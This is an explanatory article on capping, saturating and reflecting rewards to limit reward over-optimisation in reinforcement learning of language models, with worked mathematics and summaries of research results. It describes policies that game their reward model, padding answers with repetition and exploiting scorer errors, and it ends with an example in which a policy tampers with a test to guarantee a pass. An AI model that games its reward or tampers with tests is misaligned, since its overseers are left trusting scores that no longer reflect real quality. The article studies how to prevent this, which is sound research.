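# Capping a reward to stop its exploitation: clipped, saturating and reflected rewards in reinforcement learning

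## How a policy comes to exploit its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward next time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a language model, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities. If the reward tracks the wanted quality only roughly, the policy may learn to earn more reward while the quality falls. One family of remedies leaves the scorer unchanged but alters its score before the training algorithm uses it as the reward. Clipping caps the score, saturation makes it level off smoothly, and reflection makes it fall once it passes a threshold.

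### Rewards, true and substitute

The designers of a chat assistant want answers that people, on reflection, find good. This quality is the true reward, and careful human judges, a stronger model or a held-out test can measure it. Nobody can put such judges inside the training loop, where a single run may produce a million answers, as in the summarisation experiments in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The usual substitute is a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives any answer a score. That score is the proxy reward, which training maximises. Lambert acknowledges in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful the finished assistant is.

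Some tasks allow an oracle reward, a scoring function that one can treat as exact and call at will. For example, a program can compare the final line of a calculation with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few processors, divides the field into preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge, and "RL with verifiable rewards", which trains against a program.

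Researchers can also create an oracle by treating one model's scores as the true reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) does this with a design from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stands in for people and labels pairs of answers. Much smaller proxy reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, learn from those labels. The experimenter can therefore know the true reward of every answer throughout training, which no one can in real life. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

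### How a score changes the policy

In each round of training, the policy produces answers, the scorer rates them, and a policy-gradient update changes the network's parameters to raise the expected reward. In effect, the update makes each sampled answer more or less likely depending on its reward. If all the rewards are positive, however, the update raises the probability of every sampled answer, good or bad. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus the expected reward. For example, if the expected reward is 5, an answer that scores 6 has an advantage of +1 and becomes more likely, while an answer that scores 4 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely.

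Three algorithms recur in the experiments on capped rewards. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. It subtracts this prediction from the reward received and takes a plain policy-gradient step. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) usually has a critic too, but it takes several steps on each batch of answers, and its objective stops rewarding changes in the probabilities beyond a set limit. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

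Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this last design makes updates depend more on relative ranks than on absolute rewards. Each update uses the difference between an answer's reward and a baseline, which suggests that transforming the reward affects the policy mainly by changing the gaps between scores, and less by changing their overall level.

### Higher scores for worse answers

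Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps against a single small reward model, then asked it for the closest airport to Seattle. The final policy correctly named Seattle-Tacoma International in its first sentence, but continued for ten more. Most of these repeated that the airport is a major hub, and the claim that it is a popular destination for travellers from around the world appeared four times. The answer also listed commuter rail lines that Seattle does not have. Its proxy score was good but its gold score was poor, which Coste and colleagues attribute to the reward model having learned to give higher scores to long answers regardless of content.

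The proxy reward rises more or less throughout training, while the true reward rises to a peak and then declines. Over-optimisation is the stage after the peak. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward on fresh prompts as well as old ones, but its true reward falls because the proxy is an imperfect measure of it.

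A policy can come to exploit errors in its reward model without knowing anything about that model. The reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons and stays fixed while the policy changes, so, as Huang and colleagues explain, its errors grow as the answers come to differ from those it learned from. If one kind of answer scores higher than it deserves, its advantage is positive and the update makes it more likely. The policy then produces more of it, and the next update reinforces more examples of it. Errors in the other direction are not reinforced in this way, because the policy soon stops producing answers that score too low. Huang and colleagues list length, formatting, stock phrases and emojis among the patterns that policies have exploited, and Lambert adds rare words whose repetition happens to raise the score. In image generation, according to *NormGuard* (2026), the same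 process produces over-sharpened pictures with odd colours and unnatural lighting.

The usual check on a reward model is its loss on held-out comparisons, but this may not predict whether a policy will exploit it. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the reward model with the worst held-out loss did not suffer over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. The study covered only a handful of models, but it gives some reason to look for protection that does not depend on knowing where the reward model is wrong.

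An imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy still ranks answers correctly even though every score is wrong, so picking the best-scoring of many answers cannot systematically make things worse. The damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer the policy can produce. This suggests that capping a score that is only offset would discard useful information without preventing any exploitation.

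The standard precaution is to tether the policy to where it began. A KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) replaces the reward r of an answer y to a prompt x by

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ a reference model, usually the policy before training, and β the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, to take an invented case, an answer that has become a hundred times likelier than it was under the reference model pays 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46 points of reward. The penalty can work. With a single reward model and noisy labels, though, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2 to remove over-optimisation, and the policy then ended up markedly worse than it might have been. When they combined several reward models and scored each answer cautiously, by the lowest of the scores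 or with a deduction for disagreement, a weight of 0.01 was enough. The likely reason is that a KL penalty charges for distance as such. A policy that has moved a long way towards better answers pays as much as one that has moved equally far towards padding.

### Over-optimisation, collapse and stall

Three outcomes need separate names, because calling every failed run reward hacking makes the remedies impossible to compare.

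Over-optimisation is the gradual form of exploitation, and it can't be detected from the proxy reward alone. Verma mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The book deals only with rewards that a program computes, so over-optimisation can happen without a learned reward model. A program can check its criterion exactly, but that criterion usually covers only part of what the designer wants.

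Collapse is a sharp and lasting fall in true performance, often into output that is repetitive, meaningless or nearly empty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a criterion for training logs in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. A run has collapsed when, on a standard set of mathematics problems, its average reasoning is shorter than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its accuracy has stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. They rewarded a small reasoning model for correct answers, with a bonus for short ones. One run's accuracy fell from 87.8% at step 400 to 67.8% at step 800 and 59.6% at step 1,200, by which time its answers averaged 591 tokens, down from 5,553 before training. A second run with the same reward but a different random seed still had 84.4% accuracy at the end, so a single stable run is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

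When a policy collapses, its proxy reward can fall too, which makes the collapse easy to notice. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small models learning to call software tools, whose training reward fell suddenly while their KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. Fragments of the code that should open a tool call began to appear in ordinary sentences. The output format had broken, but the models' underlying ability seemed largely intact. In other cases, collapse is the last stage of over-optimisation, and the proxy reward stays high for output that nobody would want.

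A stall does no damage, but the policy stops learning even though training continues, because its answers no longer earn different rewards. In GRPO this happens whenever all the answers in a group earn the same reward. No answer is then above or below the group average, so the gradient vanishes, as Lee and colleagues note. Near-ties are common even without a cap. Huang and colleagues found that late in training, when the answers have grown alike, reward models often give a whole group almost identical scores. A cap adds more ties, because if the threshold is 5, answers that scored 7 and 9 both receive 5. This erases any real difference between them along with the spurious one. The central difficulty with capping a reward is that a flat reward removes the incentive to improve as well as the incentive to exploit the scorer.

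### Other things that go by the name of clipping

Clipping a reward means replacing every score above a threshold with the threshold, and sometimes every score below a floor with the floor. Two other operations in the same training loop have similar names.

PPO clips the ratio ρ of each token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. It maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. GRPO clips the ratio in the same way. In an invented example, a token has a probability of 0.10 in an answer with a positive advantage. Once the update has raised the probability to 0.12, raising it further in that round does not increase the objective. But the next round starts from 0.12, and after ten rounds that each reach the limit, the probability is 0.10 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 0.62. Ratio clipping therefore slows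 the policy's move toward an overrated answer but does not correct the answer's reward.

Gradient clipping acts later still. When the vector of parameter changes is longer than some limit, the algorithm shortens it to that limit, usually keeping its direction. This guards against a single unusual batch damaging the network. If the direction leads towards padded answers, training still moves the policy towards them, but in shorter steps.

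Ratio clipping has some bearing on over-optimisation, but it can fail to limit updates as intended. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied flow-matching models, which turn noise into an image over several steps. They found that the ratio in these models averages below 1, so samples with a positive advantage hardly ever reach the upper limit, and over-confident updates in their favour are not clipped. They re-centred the ratio and evened out the gradients across steps. One model then scored 0.95 on its proxy task, a rule-based test of whether pictures follow their instructions, and kept image quality at 0.89 of its original level. Without the correction, it scored 0.94 and quality fell to 0.84 of the original. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove exploitation caused by flaws in the reward itself.

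The older term "reward shaping" can also cause confusion. It once meant adding bonuses that speed up learning without changing its goal, and some researchers, such as Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), still use it that way. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a bonus equal to the difference in some potential function between successive states leaves the best policy unchanged. Clipping, saturation and reflection are meant to change the best policy, because the policy that earns the most proxy reward is the one the designers are trying to avoid.

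## Three ways to transform a score: clip, saturate, reflect

A single formula covers clipping, reflection and the unchanged score. If r is the proxy score of an output and c is the threshold, let the reward be

f(r) = min(r, c) − k · max(r − c, 0).

Below the cap c, the reward equals the score r. Above c, the reward is c − k(r − c), a straight line with slope −k. When k = −1, the reward still equals the score. When k = 0, the reward stays at c, which is clipping. When k = 1, the reward is 2c − r and falls as fast as it rose below c, which is reflection. For example, if c is 2, a score of 3 becomes a reward of 3, 2 or 1 respectively.

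Smooth saturation falls between the unchanged score and the clip, because its slope stays positive but shrinks towards zero. For example, a reward could equal the score r up to c and then continue as c + 1 − e^−(r − c), which approaches c + 1 but never reaches it. Saturating functions used in practice often have no sharp threshold and also flatten out at low scores. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract the score of a reference answer from that of the policy's answer. They pass the difference x through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

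| Shape | Slope above c | Ranking of outputs | Bounded above? | Bounded below? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (k = −1) | 1 | kept | no | no |
| Smooth saturation | positive, shrinking towards 0 | kept | yes | depends on the function |
| Clip (k = 0) | 0 | kept below c, tied above it | yes, at c | only with a floor |
| Reflection (k = 1) | −1 | kept below c, reversed above it | yes, at c | no |

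Reflection caps the reward but sets no lower limit, so a very high score can produce a very low reward. With c at 2, an outlier score of 100 becomes a reward of −96. A clip's threshold can also move. Fu and colleagues tried both a fixed ceiling, min(r, 5.0), and a clip that keeps each score within one standard deviation of the running mean. The second clip's cap rises with the mean, so it limits the reward at each moment but sets no fixed limit for the whole run.

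### The push on a policy whose scores vary

A policy's answers earn a range of scores. Suppose that the scores scatter around a mean m, and that training can raise m without altering the shape of the scatter. If m rises by a tiny amount d, every score rises by d. Answers below the threshold then gain d in reward, while the reward of answers above it changes by −kd. Averaging over all the answers and dividing by d gives the slope of the expected reward in the mean:

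dE[f(r)]/dm = P(r < c) − k · P(r > c).

This slope is the incentive to push scores higher. It is always 1 for the unchanged score. With a clip, it equals the share of answers scoring below c, so it shrinks as the policy improves but never turns negative. With reflection, it equals the share below c minus the share above, so it reaches zero when half the answers score above c and turns negative after that. The reflected reward therefore pulls the median score towards c from either side. If the reward falls more steeply above c, with slope −k, the incentive reaches zero earlier, when a fraction 1/(1 + k) of the answers scores above c. With a saturating reward, the incentive is the function's average slope over the policy's scores, which can become very small but stays positive.

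All the transformed shapes that bend only at or above c also penalize variation in scores. If one policy's answers always score c and another's score c − 1 or c + 1 with equal probability, the unchanged reward averages c for both. The second policy's average falls to c − ½ under a clip and to c − 1 under reflection. Training can therefore raise a capped reward by making the policy's scores more uniform, even if their mean doesn't change.

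The derivation assumes that all scores move together, but a policy can also exploit the reward by leaving most of its answers unchanged and giving more probability to one rare kind of answer with an enormous score.

### A rare exploit among three outputs

Suppose a policy can produce only three outputs. Before training, it gives an ordinary output with probability 0.9, a good one with probability 0.0999, and a worthless one that exploits the reward model with probability 0.0001. Their proxy scores are 0, 2 and 10, and the threshold c is 2.

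At the start of training, the expected reward with the unchanged score is about 0.2, so the good output has an advantage of about +1.8 and the exploit about +9.8. Clipping gives both an advantage of about +1.8, so an exploit that turns up in a batch still becomes more likely, but no more strongly than a good output would. Reflection turns the exploit's score of 10 into a reward of −6, which gives it an advantage of about −6.2.

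A KL penalty determines where training settles if it runs to its optimum. At that point the reward minus the penalty, f(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], must be equal for every output y. If it were not, moving a little probability from an output with a lower value to one with a higher value would improve the total. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(f(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal proof of the same formula. With β = 1, and with the invented saturating function from above added for comparison, the three outputs end up with these shares:

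| Reward | Exploit's reward | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% |
| Saturating | just under 3 | 54.9% | 45.0% | 0.12% |
| Clipped | 2 | 54.9% | 45.0% | 0.05% |
| Reflected | −6 | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.00002% |

The unchanged reward multiplies the exploit's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which more than makes up for its initial rarity. Strengthening the penalty to β = 2 while leaving the score unchanged also reduces the exploit's share, to 1.3%, but the good output then gets only 22.9%, about half of what it gets with a clipped score at β = 1.

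Under the clip, the good output and the exploit both receive a reward of 2. Both probabilities therefore contain the same factor e^(2/β), and the ratio of the exploit's probability to the good output's stays at its reference value, 0.0001/0.0999, for every positive β. Lowering β weakens the penalty and moves probability from the ordinary output to the other two, without favouring the exploit over the good output. At β = 0.5, the good output has a probability of 85.8% and the exploit 0.09%, whereas the unchanged score would give the exploit 99.99%. As β approaches zero under the clip, the good output approaches 99.9% and the exploit 0.1%.

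Saturation does not guarantee this, because the reward keeps a small slope. The exploit's reward is still about 1 higher than the good output's, which multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the good output's by about e^(1/β). That factor is less than 3 under a firm penalty (β = 1), but about 22,000 under a weak one (β = 0.1), which makes the exploit 22 times as likely as the good output.

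The clip's guarantee depends on the reference policy. If the good output and the exploit had each started with a probability of 5%, clipping at β = 1 would have given each 22.5%. The guarantee also depends on the threshold, because the two rewards are equal only if the good output scores at least c. With c at 5, clipping at β = 1 would give the exploit a probability of 0.9% rather than 0.05%. The guarantee also requires some penalty, however small. At β = 0, every mixture of the good output and the exploit earns the same expected reward, so the objective does not favour the reference mixture.

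### Picking the best of n answers

The same transformations can behave quite differently when there is no training. In best-of-n selection, a fixed policy produces n answers to a prompt and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score, so only the order of the scores matters. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) explains that a strictly increasing function preserves this order. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to best-of-n and concludes that no strictly increasing transformation of the score changes the expected true reward. Smooth saturation, which alters training by shrinking the gaps between rewards, therefore has no effect here except through rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid of any number above 18 rounds to exactly 1, so different scores can become tied.

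Clipping creates ties, so it requires a rule for breaking them. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) allows any fixed order, such as alphabetical, while Gui and colleagues choose at random among the tied answers. Random choice is safer under a clip because a fixed order could happen to put the exploits first.

With the three outputs above, best-of-n on the unchanged score returns the exploit whenever the sample contains one. The chance is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or 9.5% for n = 1,000 and 63% for n = 10,000. Clipping the score at 2 and breaking ties at random keeps the chance at or below 0.1%, because only one in a thousand of the outputs at the cap is an exploit. Reflection ranks the exploit below the ordinary output, so best-of-n returns it only if all n sampled outputs are exploits.

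In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove a guarantee for a closely related method, which returns a random answer from the top 1/M of the sample. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the reference model. For ordinary best-of-n, their upper bound on the shortfall includes a term that grows roughly in proportion to n times the proxy's error rate, which is how often the proxy and the true reward rank a pair of reference answers differently. The bound for their method contains M times the error rate instead, so this term does not grow as more answers are drawn. With a small M, however, the method cannot concentrate as strongly on rare, high-quality answers.

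Sriraman and Block's result also applies to clipping, which they do not discuss. If a fraction 1/M of the reference model's answers score at least c, then as n grows, best-of-n on the clipped score with random tie-breaking approaches picking a random answer from that fraction. In the three-output example, M is 10. The clipped KL optimum approaches the same distribution as β goes to zero. In both limits, clipping keeps only the answers that score at least c, in the same relative proportions as in the reference model.

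Some selection methods do respond to the size of the gaps between scores. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the answer's score and a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use it in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* to hedge against a misleading proxy. A saturating transformation would change these probabilities because it shrinks the differences between the exponents.

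### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Khalaf and colleagues ask what happens to the true reward as selection becomes stronger. They replace each proxy score by its quantile u, the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score lower. If q(u) is the average true reward of outputs at that quantile, the expected true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ is the probability density of the winner's quantile. It concentrates near 1 as n grows, and at n = 64 the winner is above the 99th percentile about half the time. With large n, the result therefore depends on the reward model's accuracy on a small set of outputs that hardly affects its average accuracy.

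In their toy example, the true reward at score percentile u is q(u), which is proportional to u¹²(1 − u) and scaled to a maximum of 1. It rises with the score until about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero. Their formula gives an expected true reward of 0.19 for a single random answer, 0.68 for the highest-scoring of 12 or 13 answers, and 0.32 for the highest-scoring of 80.

Their main theorem states that, as n grows, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the last pattern "reward grokking". The pattern depends on whether q rises or falls at its two ends. They call the theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, although it also allows the true reward to improve throughout.

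The theorem as stated is too strong because it assumes little about the true reward beyond its being bounded. For example, q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰ stays between 0 and 1, and the integral gives V(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 100). This rises from 0.42 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.45 at n = 26, and climbs again to 0.58 at n = 100. The proof seems to fail because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that varies with n.

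Gui and colleagues, who build on the same framework, give a rule that does hold: the best-of-n curve V has no more turning points than q. If true reward never falls as the score quantile rises, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, and if q has a single peak, so does V. The counterexample fits this rule because its q has two turning points.

Saturation leaves q as it is, but clipping and reflection change the outcome. Khalaf and colleagues do not apply either to their toy example, but the effects are easy to calculate. Suppose the threshold is at the peak of q, at u = 12/13. As n grows, true reward under clipping with random tie-breaking approaches 0.71, the average above the threshold. This is slightly better than the 0.68 that the best choice of n achieves without clipping. Reflection selects outputs ever closer to the threshold, so true reward approaches its maximum of 1. If the threshold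 is too low, at u = 0.7, true reward under clipping still approaches 0.59, but reflection converges on outputs at the 70th percentile, with a true reward of 0.14, which is worse than picking at random. In this example, reflection is much more sensitive than clipping to where the threshold is placed.

Khalaf and colleagues adjust the strength of selection instead. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the n or λ at which true reward stops rising. It needs a sample of outputs with known true rewards, and a stronger judge might provide those rewards. In one test they used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy among the top-scoring ones. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onwards. They also trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, following the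 design of Coste and colleagues, and in some runs true reward rose and then fell. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection.

Whether q bends down depends largely on the proxy's errors at extreme scores. Gui and colleagues analyse a score that equals a bounded true reward plus an independent error. With normally distributed errors, very high scores remain a sign of quality, and stronger selection keeps improving the answers. With heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are more common, the highest scores eventually come from error alone, and the selected answers become no better than random ones. If the errors are not independent of the true reward and vary most among the worst answers, selection can do worse than random even when the errors are normally distributed.

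Declines in true reward at high scores were uncommon in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. In six of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was less often correct than the average answer, and all six involved the same set of programming problems. In best-of-n selection, accuracy clearly rose and then fell for only one reward model, peaking at n = 2 and ending 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. Three others made results worse starting at n = 2. Where true reward keeps rising with the score, clipping harms best-of-n because it replaces the top-ranked answer with a random one from above the cap. But pools of 32 answers provide little evidence about much stronger selection. By Gui and colleagues' bound, a flaw confined to the top 0.01% of outputs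 has almost no effect until n approaches 10,000.

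## What a bound on the reward can and cannot guarantee

Clipping, reflection and most saturating functions put a ceiling on the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) makes the clearest theoretical case for a ceiling by showing that, without one, a KL penalty may fail to restrain the policy at all.

### Heavy tails make exploitation cheap

The result depends on how often the reference model's outputs receive extreme scores. A distribution of scores X is heavy-tailed if

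e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0,

which means that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the proxy score has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the reference model. Then for any target M, however high, and any KL budget ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy score above M and a KL divergence below ε. The theorem covers language models because each token simply extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished answer.

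The proof constructs the policy by raising the probability of scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t, where c is the desired gain. Outputs that score above t then contribute at least c to the average, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log[1/P(X > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

As an invented example, let P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1, and suppose we raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, with c = 10. At t = 1,000, this probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, which adds about 15 points to the average score and gives a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the average score rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the tail were exponential, with P(X > x) = e⁻ˣ, the gain in average score and the KL divergence would both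 be about 10 at either value of t.

The true reward may not improve. If the true reward has a light-tailed distribution, its average approaches the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. The policy gets its very large proxy reward from outputs it almost never produces, and otherwise behaves like the reference model. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow large.

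A reward capped at B cannot have a heavy upper tail, because P(X > x) is zero for every x above B. If rewards lie between 0 and B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy at KL divergence d from the reference policy can gain at most B√(d/2) in average reward. For B = 1 and d = 0.0003, that limit is about 0.012.

The ceiling has to apply to each output's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues also consider applying a bounded function, such as the sigmoid, to the average score instead. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost no reward, so the KL divergence of the best policies shrinks towards zero and the true reward falls back to the reference level.

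Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which implies a light tail, though its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny share of all possible sequences, so a heavy tail remains possible.

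As with best-of-n selection, a light tail does not make a proxy safe if its errors depend on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are independent of the true reward, the true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided both have light tails and the true reward has no maximum. They acknowledge that real errors seem to violate independence. In their counterexample, true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact, except that outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 get an additional normal error with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet the highest scores come almost entirely from these outputs. As selection becomes stronger, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs near 1 need smaller errors to reach a high score,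 and smaller errors are much more likely in a normal tail. Capping the proxy does not correct errors that lift mediocre outputs up to the cap.

A bound on the reward can also introduce an error. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a trading agent with a clipped reward has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limits.

### How much likelier an output can become

How much a ceiling protects depends on its height relative to the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues do not state the following bound, but it takes two steps from the formula for the KL optimum, π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(f(y)/β) / Z. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the factor e^(f(y)/β) is at most e^(B/β). Z is the reference model's average of the same factor, so it is at least 1. Therefore

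π(y) / π₀(y) ≤ e^(B/β).

For B = 1 and β = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was. An exploit with an initial probability of one in a billion therefore stays below 0.003%, but one that starts at one in ten thousand could reach 69% if it earned the full reward and everything else earned nothing.

At β = 0.005, the factor is e²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. The policy would still almost never produce the high-scoring token sequence from the search above, because its probability under the chat model is about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Padding and repetition are far more probable than that. With a weak KL penalty, a ceiling alone guarantees almost nothing about the final policy, although it still limits the variance of returns during training.

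The bound is tighter if the reference model's average reward m is high, because Z is at least e^(m/β). The largest possible factor is then e^((B − m)/β), which is about 148 for B = 1, m = 0.5 and β = 0.1. This version does not require a lower limit on the reward, so it also holds for reflected rewards.

Clipping adds a limit that does not depend on β. If a fraction q of the reference model's outputs earn the full reward B, they alone contribute q · e^(B/β) to Z, so no output can become more than 1/q times as likely. If one output in ten earns the full reward, the factor is at most 10, however weak the penalty. This limit kept the exploit to 0.1% in the three-output example.

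These limits apply to the policy that maximises the penalised reward, which training may not reach. A weaker limit applies to any policy that scores higher than the reference model on the penalised reward, even if training is unfinished. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most B/β, because otherwise the penalty would exceed the reward gained. For B = 1, the limit is 10 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.005.

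### Why no transformation makes a proxy unhackable

A stronger guarantee would be that raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. Its theorem states that over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. The abstract mentions only the constant case.

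The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted average whose weights depend on the policy. For a policy that produces a single answer, the weights are the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Training can shift these probabilities slightly in any direction, so unless exactly the same shifts raise the expected values of two non-constant reward functions, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

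Clipping makes even a perfectly accurate reward hackable in this sense. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 6, and the cap is 2. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 2 before and after clipping. A policy that gives the worst and best answers equally often averages 3 before clipping and 1 after. The clipped reward therefore ranks the worse policy higher, although clipping never reverses the order of two individual answers.

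Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to clipping, although they do not discuss it. When a policy produces a single scored answer, a transformed proxy is unhackable only if it is constant or equals a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. If two answers have the same score but different true rewards, no function of the score can meet that condition unless it is constant.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, which always allow unhackable pairs of rewards where neither reward is constant and the two are not equivalent. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach the relevant policies. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of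 hacking. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting either the available policies or the optimisation.

### Bounding the loss with a chi-squared penalty

A guarantee becomes possible if it takes account of how far the policy has moved. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r > 0 under the reference policy. Let ΔP and ΔR be the changes in average proxy and true reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

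ΔR ≥ (1/r) · [ΔP − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the new policy's average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1. The new policy must not produce anything that the reference policy never produces.

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the probability ratio, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so χ² increases far more when a policy makes rare outputs common. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising t from a thousand to a million cuts the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 but raises χ² from about 100,000 to 100 million. For agents that act over many steps, the formula compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, because small changes in individual actions can lead to very different states.

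Combining this theorem with the 1/q limit, a step that Laidlaw and colleagues do not take, shows what a clip can guarantee. As the KL penalty weakens, the clipped optimum approaches a random choice among the reference outputs that reach the cap, for which χ² = 1/q − 1. Suppose that proxy scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward. In standard deviations, the theorem then gives:

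| Share of reference outputs at the cap | χ² | Change in unclipped proxy score | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +0.80 | at least +0.25 |
| 10% | 9 | +1.75 | at least −0.06 |
| 1% | 99 | +2.67 | at least −4.1 |

A cap guarantees an improvement if half of the outputs reach it, but allows a severe loss if only the top 1% do.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties on a language model, using a larger reward model as the oracle. The best chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty, 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The 0.13 gap between the two penalties is smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 across five seeds. Differences were larger in a simulation of insulin dosing, where penalties on the states reached improved on the reference policy but penalties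 on individual actions did not. The theorem does not guarantee that training can make the right-hand side positive, and estimating r requires some measurements of true reward.

### Bounded goals and the satisficer debate

A bounded goal does not imply bounded effort, according to an older argument about hypothetical, highly capable agents. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, describes an agent whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Painting more cars adds no utility, but raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 increases expected utility, so the agent may go to extreme lengths to do it.

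The same can happen with a capped reward when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose honest work passes a test 95% of the time, tampering with the test always produces a pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the difference of 0.05 in expected reward multiplies the odds of tampering over honest work by 1.65. At β = 0.005, it multiplies them by 22,000. The 1/q limit offers little protection here, because only tampering earns the full expected reward.

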